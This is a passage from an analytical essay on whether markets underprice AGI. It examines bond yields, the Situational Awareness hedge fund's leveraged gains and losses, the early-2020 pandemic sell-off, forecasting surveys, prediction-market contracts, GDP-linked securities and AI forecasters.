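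Short sellers of bonds gain when yields rise, whatever the cause, so a profit would not show that AI had raised yields. ING's strategists estimated that AI caused a fifth of a more recent rise. If it caused the same share of this one, it contributed less than $5 of the gain per $100 of bonds sold short.

The bet may also pay off too late. Suppose yields rise by three points only after AGI has made everyone ten times as rich. If an extra dollar is then worth a tenth as much to the short seller, a gain of $44 is worth only what $4.40 is worth now. If AGI kills everyone before yields rise, the bet pays nothing. Chow and colleagues reply that this objection holds only if AI arrives very suddenly and investors notice nothing beforehand. People who expect several years of visibly faster growth should expect yields to rise while money is still useful.

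Chow and colleagues also suggest borrowing money now and spending it, for example on AI safety research. Borrowing to spend makes sense even if the market never corrects its mistake. But a short seller usually can't spend the proceeds, because the broker keeps them as collateral. Households can take out loans, but at higher rates than the government pays, and they have to repay the loans if AGI doesn't arrive. So people who expect AGI soon may be unable to borrow enough to affect interest rates.

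Some people have made the bond trade anyway. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds. But the best-known investor who expects fast AI progress chose shares.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. He then started a hedge fund of the same name. According to The Free Press, the fund bought shares in chipmakers and data center companies and bet against software companies such as Salesforce, which Aschenbrenner expected AI to replace.

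The fund's official filings show how quickly it grew but not how well its investments performed. Arkolith, a website that compiles such filings, lists reported holdings of $255 million at the end of 2024 and $13.7 billion in March 2026. These totals include money from new clients, leave out private investments, and count options at the full value of the shares they control, even when the options are bets that those shares will fall. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) describes a later drop in reported holdings that could be mistaken for a 92% loss, but the fund had sold most of its shares.

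Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, lists the fund's returns for most of its history, and Dina gives the loss for the third quarter of 2026:

| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested at the start of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | +67% | $167 |
| July–September 2025 | +33% | $222 |
| October–December 2025 | +56% | $346 |
| January–June 2026 | +439% | $1,868 |
| July–September 2026 | −65% | $654 |

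Someone who invested in April 2025 still had more than six times their money after the crash, but someone who invested at the end of June 2026 had lost about two-thirds of it. The fund managed far more money in 2026 than in 2025, so its clients as a group did much worse than the table suggests. Jane Street, a trading firm that invested in the fund, said its stake was flat for the year after July, while the fund itself was still up 80% (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Jane Street may have invested some of its money after the year's largest gains.

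Borrowing caused much of the damage. In two weeks in July, most of the fund's favorite AI shares fell by more than 30%, while the software shares it had bet against rose by a similar amount. If a fund buys $200 of shares with $100 of its own money and $100 of borrowed money, a 30% fall leaves it with $140 of shares. It still owes $100, so only $40 of its own money is left, a loss of 60%. Its lenders then demand more cash as security (a margin call), and the fund has to sell shares if it can't find the cash elsewhere. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) mentions leverage of up to 400%. With $4 of shares for each $1 of its own money, a fund loses everything if the shares fall by 25%.

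Citadel, a much larger investment firm, paid less than the market price for the shares that the fund had financed with borrowed money. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) report in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that shares in the fund's portfolio rose once news of the sale came out. Citadel later sold its purchases at a profit, according to *Hedge fund of the year* (2026).

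This looks a lot like the process Shleifer and Vishny described, with lenders in the place of nervous clients. In a letter that Sen and Saini (2026) quote, Aschenbrenner compared it to a bank run, because traders also sold other shares they associated with the fund. Jane Street lost about $15 billion that month on this and other bets, and closed many of its positions in the areas where it had lost money. Informed investors were therefore selling AI shares for reasons that had little to do with AI.

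But Citadel's purchase, agreed in about a day, is also evidence that markets can correct some errors quickly. Citadel was betting that a rushed sale had pushed prices too low, which it could confirm within weeks and without any opinion about AGI. Specialists are much better at correcting such errors than errors about the economy in 2040.

### Skill, luck and leverage

Brown argues that the 439% return should have worried the fund's clients. His argument uses a formula that the scientist John Kelly published in 1956 for how much to bet when one has an advantage. Let μ be the expected annual return on some shares above the return on cash, σ their volatility, and f the dollars of shares held for each dollar of one's own money. The typical growth rate above cash is then

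fμ − f²σ²/2

If a fund borrows to hold f dollars of shares for each dollar of its own money, its expected gains rise in proportion to f, but the damage from volatility rises in proportion to f². The fund grows fastest when f equals μ/σ², where μ is the shares' expected annual return above cash and σ is their annual volatility. At twice that level, it grows no faster than cash. Brown generously assumes that AI shares beat cash by 40% a year, with volatility of 50%. The best choice is then $1.60 of shares for each $1 of the fund's own money.

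The table extends Brown's example to other amounts of borrowing. It also shows how often a fund with no advantage would return 439% in half a year, assuming returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and lenders never intervene.

| Shares per $1 of own money | Typical annual growth above cash, with Brown's advantage | Chance of a 439% half-year, with the advantage | Chance with no advantage |
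|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 32% | Less than 1 in 100,000 | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| $1.60 | 38% | 1 in 280 | 1 in 1,800 |
| $3.20 | 0% | 1 in 15 | 1 in 50 |
| $4.00 | −33% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 35 |

If a fund borrows enough to hold $4 of shares for every $1 of its capital, a brilliant investor is only about three times as likely as one with no advantage to return 439% in half a year. If 35 funds with no advantage borrowed that much, one of them would probably get that return, and the news would cover that fund. Funds that made the same bets a little earlier or later and closed after heavy losses get much less attention.

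The fund's earlier returns make pure luck less likely, but they aren't independent successes, since they all depended on the same boom in AI hardware. Investors could also make a similar bet without a detailed analysis of AI, as South Korean households did when they borrowed record amounts to buy shares in the country's two big memory-chip makers. The main Korean index more than doubled in the year to June 22, then lost about a third of its value by early August.

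Aschenbrenner's predictions are better evidence of skill than the returns are, because he published them before he had a fund. According to the New Yorker article that Varun quotes, he correctly predicted enormous spending on AI infrastructure and trouble for software companies. Other investors had underestimated both. But someone could have predicted both without expecting AGI, and the fund could profit from both without AGI arriving. Its gains are therefore better evidence that investors underestimated AI spending than that they underestimate AGI.

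For the same reasons, the crash isn't evidence that Aschenbrenner was wrong about AI. The surviving holdings included a $5 billion stake in Anthropic. Brown points out that no bank would lend against private shares that are so hard to sell, so no bank could force the fund to sell them. Anthropic's being closed to the public kept many informed investors out, but it also protected those who got in from having to sell at a bad time. Aschenbrenner now plans to rebuild the fund and borrow again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

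### The pandemic in early 2020

People who think markets are ignoring AGI often point to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. China locked down Wuhan on January 23, 2020. Over the next four weeks the S&P 500 rose about 2%, reaching a record on February 19. It then fell 34% in less than five weeks.

Investors were probably too slow to react. In mid-February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch was already warning that 40% to 70% of people could catch the virus. Insurance against corporate defaults was still so cheap that Bill Ackman's fund, Pershing Square, bought protection for $27 million and made $2.6 billion from it within weeks. Very successful investors missed the danger too. investingLive's *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout* (2020) notes that two funds run by Renaissance Technologies lost 17% and 13% in March, when the S&P 500 lost about 12.5%. Renaissance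 became famous by finding patterns in large amounts of past data, which helps little with an event that has few precedents.

But a late crash doesn't prove that the earlier price was unreasonable. If investors in February 2020 saw a 10% chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by 34%, shares should have been only 3.4% cheaper, and good news could have hidden that difference. Health authorities had contained SARS in 2003, so a low probability wasn't absurd, although it was harder to defend by mid-February.

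Some prices did react early. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 1.9% at the start of January to below 1.6% on February 19. Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (2020) that shares of US companies with more exposure to China were already doing worse than others before the crash. The S&P 500 returned to a record in August, after the government and the Federal Reserve spent and lent enormous sums. Someone who bet against shares in February and held until August would have lost money despite being right about the pandemic.

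The evidence suggests that the overall level of share prices was briefly wrong, perhaps partly because people underestimate exponential growth. This is a weaker precedent for an error about AGI that lasts for years. Ackman could lose only the cost of the insurance and needed his clients to be patient for about a month. Investors who doubted the pandemic also had to change their minds once hospitals in northern Italy filled up. Investors who doubt AGI may not see an equally clear signal in economic statistics until growth has already accelerated, and by then a fund that bet on AGI in 2023 might have lost its clients.

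## How to measure the gap

A wrong price can last for years, so waiting for traders to correct it is a slow way to find out whether AI progress is underpriced. A quicker way is to compare what a price implies with what forecasters believe today. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose one event and one date, such as economic growth of 30% in any year up to 2040.
2. Ask each group for its probabilities at several dates, not just for a best guess.
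3. Convert the forecasts and the prices to the same unit.
4. Write down the assumptions behind the conversion, and repeat it with different ones.
5. Score the forecasts that come due, and use the scores to decide how far to trust the rest.

Skipping the first two steps causes much of the confusion about when experts expect AGI. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050. AGI had arrived by September 2026 under Jensen Huang's definition.

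The experts' 2050 date for AGI assumes that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Under that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the experts don't reach an even chance until about 2057.

The choice of unit can change which disagreement looks largest. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 and subject experts gave it 8.6%, a difference of about six percentage points. The two groups gave 9.3% and 21.4% to the score AI reached on the MATH test, a difference of 12 points. But the experts' odds were four times the superforecasters' for the Olympiad and only 2.7 times for MATH, so in log-odds they disagreed more about the Olympiad.

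A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and confident mistakes lower their scores sharply.

### Three beliefs and one bond yield

Suppose an AI researcher gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. Spread evenly over 14 years, that is an annual chance of 4.8%, which should add nearly five percentage points to long-term real yields. This assumes that AI brings either 30% growth or extinction, and that the annual chance stays at 4.8% after 2040. If the researcher instead thinks that AI will never arrive if it hasn't by then, the same 50% forecast implies an average annual chance of only 2.3% over the life of a 30-year bond, and the yield should rise by 2.3 points.

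The median economist in the Karger survey forecast growth of 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above typical official and private forecasts for the medium run. Under the Ramsey rule, investors who agreed with the economists would want interest rates about half a point higher if σ is 1, or a full point higher if σ is 2.

The same economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance and expected growth to be 1.3 to 1.5 points higher under it than under slow progress. That chance adds about 0.2 points to expected growth and to yields, which is part of the half point above. Most of the rest comes from the 47% chance they gave moderate progress.

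To compare these beliefs with actual yields, we also need an estimate of what yields would be if investors ignored AI. The table uses two estimates, 2.8% from Chow and colleagues' model and 1.6%, which was the actual 30-year real yield at the end of 2022.

| Belief | Rise in the 30-year real yield | Predicted yield, starting from 2.8% | Predicted yield, starting from 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 | 4.8 points | 7.6% | 6.4% |
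| Growth of 2.5% a year | 0.5 points | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 14% chance of rapid progress, with modest growth | 0.2 points | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| *Actual yield, November 19, 2026* | | *3.24%* | *3.24%* |

Yields are between 3.2 and 4.4 points too low if the researcher is right, but either about right or more than a point too high if the economists are. So how mispriced a bond looks depends on whose forecast we use.

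The effect of rapid AI progress on growth matters as much as its probability. A 14% chance of rapid progress over the five years to the end of 2030 is about 3% a year. If rapid progress brought 30% growth, then at the same 3% annual chance yields should rise by about three points instead of 0.2, even with no change in beliefs about AI's capabilities.

LEAP's forecasts differ from each other almost as much. Its experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to agriculture's, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. If we count both as transformative AI, a 35% chance by 2040 is about 3% a year, which again implies three extra percentage points of yield. But the median forecast from the panel's economists was only 2.5% growth. Economists and other experts disagree, which explains part of the difference. Counting these impacts as transformative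 AI is also doubtful, because agriculture took thousands of years to spread and never caused anything like 30% growth.

### AGI forecasts on prediction platforms

Several websites publish a running forecast of AGI. On Metaculus, people forecast without betting money. On Manifold they bet play money, written Ṁ, and on Kalshi and Polymarket they bet real money.

The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) has a median of April 15, 2030. In October 2025 the median was October 2033, so it has moved three and a half years earlier in about 13 months. Kalshi's real-money contract instead pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* Polymarket's has almost the same rule, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data.

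| Platform | Event | Forecast | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and tests of robotics and knowledge | Median April 2030 | 1,900 forecasters |
| Manifold | AI passes a high-quality adversarial Turing test | Mean 2046 (May 2026) | 1,100 traders, Ṁ1.1 million |
| Manifold | AI can do any intellectual task a person can, before 2028 | 15% (May 2026) | 305 traders, Ṁ150,000 |
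| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | Real money |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 11–15% (late 2025) | 504 traders, $78,000 (June 2026) |

The Kalshi prices are probably many months old, since 15% would be very high for an announcement in the last weeks of 2026. The Information reported in late 2025 that prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026.

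Kalshi's 44% is the market price of OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, which isn't the same as the chance of AGI by then. OpenAI could announce AGI early to impress investors, or build it and avoid the word. Another company might get there first, and Google DeepMind was the favorite in two Manifold markets in late 2025. Huang's declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI doesn't count under these rules, because he doesn't speak for the company.

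The headline date in Manifold's *AGI When?* is also misleading, because it is an average and traders treat the last year, 2049, as "2049 or later." The average rose from 2036 in March 2026 to 2046 by May, a change more likely to come from a few traders than from news about AI. The 2046 average also fits badly with Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, which stood at 15%. If AGI has a 15% chance of arriving before 2028, an average of 2046 leaves almost no chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2048. The two markets' definitions of AGI differ, but probably not by enough to explain the mismatch.

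Averages and medians can differ even when the definition is the same. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus' criteria but has an average of 2036. A small chance of a very late date raises an average much more than a median. The market also has only 23 traders, so it may be wrong.

To compare any of these dates with bond yields, we need a growth forecast. Metaculus has one, from only 35 people. Their median forecast for world growth five years after AGI is 7.4%, and the middle half of forecasts ranges from 3.4% to 11.6%. World growth is normally about 3%, so the median implies that AGI would add roughly 4.4 percentage points. Assuming US growth rises by the same amount five years after AGI, an April 2030 arrival would raise average growth over the life of a 30-year bond by about 3.2 points. Arrival in 2050, the LEAP experts' date, would raise it by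 only about 0.2 points. This calculation is crude because it treats both dates as certain, but the estimated increase differs 15-fold depending on which group's date we use.

### Why long-dated contracts are unreliable

A contract that pays in 2040 ties up the trader's money until then. Suppose every informed trader knows that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the deadline, and safe bonds pay 5% a year. A "yes" share pays $1 at the deadline if AGI has arrived, and a "no" share pays $1 if it hasn't. With 14 years to wait, an informed trader would pay at most 15 cents for "yes" and 35 cents for "no." Since the two prices add up to about $1, "yes" can trade between 15 and 65 cents without giving an informed trader a reason to buy either share.

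| Years until the contract pays | Prices of "yes" that informed traders would leave alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29–33 cents |
| 3 | 26–40 cents |
| 14 | 15–65 cents |

Anyone who trades for fun can set the price within that range. A platform could remove most of the problem by paying traders a market rate of interest on their money.

Traders also have little money to win. The 504 traders in Polymarket's 2026 contract had traded about $155 each by June, and the market had about $9,100 of liquidity, the money available to trade against. A trader who knew the right price could have made a few thousand dollars at most, which wouldn't pay for much research. The 2025 version of the contract attracted $358,000, according to Struct.

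Traders bet much more on events that will soon be settled. In June 2026 Polymarket's contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of the month had a volume of $1.82 million, 23 times that of the AGI contract. The Information reported nearly $10 million of bets on a single OpenAI model. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had attracted about $319,000 by November.

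AGI could also change what the winnings are worth. Let p be the probability of AGI, and m the value of an extra dollar if AGI arrives, relative to its value if it doesn't. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the price of "yes" is then

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If traders think AGI is 50% likely and will make them so rich that an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them, they will pay only nine cents for a "yes" contract that pays a dollar. If they instead expect AGI to take their livelihoods, so that an extra dollar is worth three times as much, they will pay 75 cents. So the price could be far below or far above the probability traders believe, and we couldn't tell which from the price alone. This matters little for a contract that ends within months, because an announcement by OpenAI wouldn't make people rich or poor that quickly.

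Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen. Platforms without money have the same problem. Forecasters on Metaculus give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, but if that happened, nobody would be left to give them a bad score.

### Better instruments

No existing instrument measures investors' beliefs about AI cleanly, but they have different weaknesses, so it helps to use several.

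| Instrument | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation-protected bonds | Investors have a great deal of money at stake | Yields also depend on deficits, saving and central banks |
| Shares | Prices respond quickly to news | Prices depend on which companies profit |
| Land and very long leases | Values depend on the distant future | Nobody can easily bet against them |
| Prediction markets | The event has a written definition | Long-dated contracts are thin and tie up money |
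| Surveys and forecasting platforms | People can give probabilities for any date | Respondents have little to lose |
| GDP-linked securities | Prices depend directly on growth | Hardly any exist |

Chow and colleagues mention research on the discount rates implied by rental contracts of up to 1,000 years. The estimates are surprisingly low, certainly under 10%. That seems to be evidence that people don't expect explosive growth, but owners and tenants have no easy way to profit from correcting a wrong price.

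Short-dated milestones avoid most of the problems with long contracts, but they help only if we know what they imply about AGI, which we can learn by asking forecasters conditional questions. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of handling month-long tasks by the end of 2027, and gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if that happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability of AGI by 2035 should then be 40%, and at the end of 2027 it should move to roughly 60% or 20%. If AI reaches the milestone and the forecaster still says 40%, they should be able to name other news that lowered it. This would be a useful test for LEAP's members, whose long-term views have changed little despite large short-term surprises.

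Prediction markets rarely offer conditional questions because, as Alexander explains, the platform has to refund the bets if the condition isn't met, and such questions attract fewer customers than sports. The answers are also easy to misinterpret. If forecasters expect higher interest rates if AGI arrives by 2030, they may think AGI will raise rates. But they may instead think that heavy borrowing by companies for data centers would both raise rates and make AGI more likely, in which case their forecast doesn't measure the effect of AGI.

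GDP-linked securities would address the weakest part of the bond-market argument, the step from growth to interest rates. Chow and colleagues call for GDP-linked bonds, GDP swaps and yes-or-no contracts on GDP, all traded enough to give reliable prices. The principal of a GDP-linked bond could rise with the size of the economy, as the principal of TIPS rises with consumer prices. If ten-year TIPS yielded 2.9% and the GDP-linked bond yielded 0.9% plus growth, the two would pay the same if the economy grew by 2% a year. Investors who expected 5% growth would buy the GDP-linked bond, pushing up that break-even rate. Analysts could then use the rate to estimate roughly what growth investors expected, without the Ramsey rule or an estimate of σ.

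The break-even rate would probably be too low, because investors would want extra return for holding a bond that paid the most when everyone was already rich. It also wouldn't reflect the risk of extinction, which would make both bonds worthless. The contract would have to specify which estimate of GDP counts, because statisticians revise their figures for years.

In a GDP swap, the buyer pays a fixed rate and the seller pays the actual growth rate. On a $100 million swap at 2%, the buyer would receive $1 million after a year of 3% growth. Traders would have to put up only part of the $100 million as collateral, so a swap would tie up less money than a bond. Argentina, Greece and Ukraine have issued securities linked to their growth, but the US Treasury has not.

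The best way to compare the public with experts is to ask everyone the same question at the same time, as LEAP does. This removes differences in wording, but people can still understand the same words differently. Individual answers are also noisy. Over nine months, 15% of LEAP's participants raised their rating of AI's impact by more than one level on the ten-point scale and 11% lowered it by more than one, while the experts' average rose by only 0.2. A small survey could therefore easily show a gap that doesn't exist.

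### AI forecasters

AI systems could make forecasting much cheaper. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer far more questions, including a forecast for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions.

The evidence that AI systems now match top human forecasters comes from standard questions. In the spring of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots on Metaculus by 1.25 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the margin was 20 points. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That lead could also be due to chance, and the institute extrapolated the human score because it last collected superforecasters'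 predictions in 2024.

When the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on standard ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters. The institute is also using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI can predict the effect of a single change. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with the US economy.

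A more serious problem for measuring underpricing is that AI forecasters may copy the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the question, but the objection is a good one. An AI system that repeats the market price can score very well without helping researchers decide whether the price is wrong. They could test for copying by withholding prices and checking how much the system's forecasts change.

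AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and it solved one.

### Telling a shared bias from noise

If experts, investors and AI systems all underestimate AI, comparing them with each other will not reveal the full error. Suppose experts give an event a 20% chance, investors act as if it has a 10% chance, and the evidence supports 40%. The gap between experts and investors is 10 points, but investors are wrong by 30. The main way to detect the other 20 points is to score past forecasts against outcomes, which is difficult because past errors tend to share causes.

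A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with each other, they contain about as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions are worth fewer than two. Adding 80 more questions about the same year would barely help, because they would mostly measure the same surprise again.

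Ranking the forecasters doesn't solve the problem either. Todd's ranking, which puts company leaders first, roughly matches the order of how much progress each group expected. In a year of unexpectedly fast progress, the most optimistic group will usually do best even if every group reasons equally well. The ranking would be much better evidence of skill if the same groups also ranked highest in a year of slow progress.

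Separating bias from luck therefore takes several years, each with its own surprises. Suppose chance puts METR's time horizons about one doubling above or below a reasonable forecast each year, and forecasters are also biased low by half a doubling. The bias would take about 16 years to reach two standard errors. A bias of a full doubling would take about four. Both estimates assume that each year's surprise is independent of the last. The difficulty of detecting bias may be why some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a problem.

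Experiments can find some biases faster. For example, researchers could randomly assign forecasters either to extrapolate a trend before answering or to answer directly, then compare their errors on the same questions. Both groups would face the same AI developments, so with enough forecasters, a consistent difference in their errors would come from the method.
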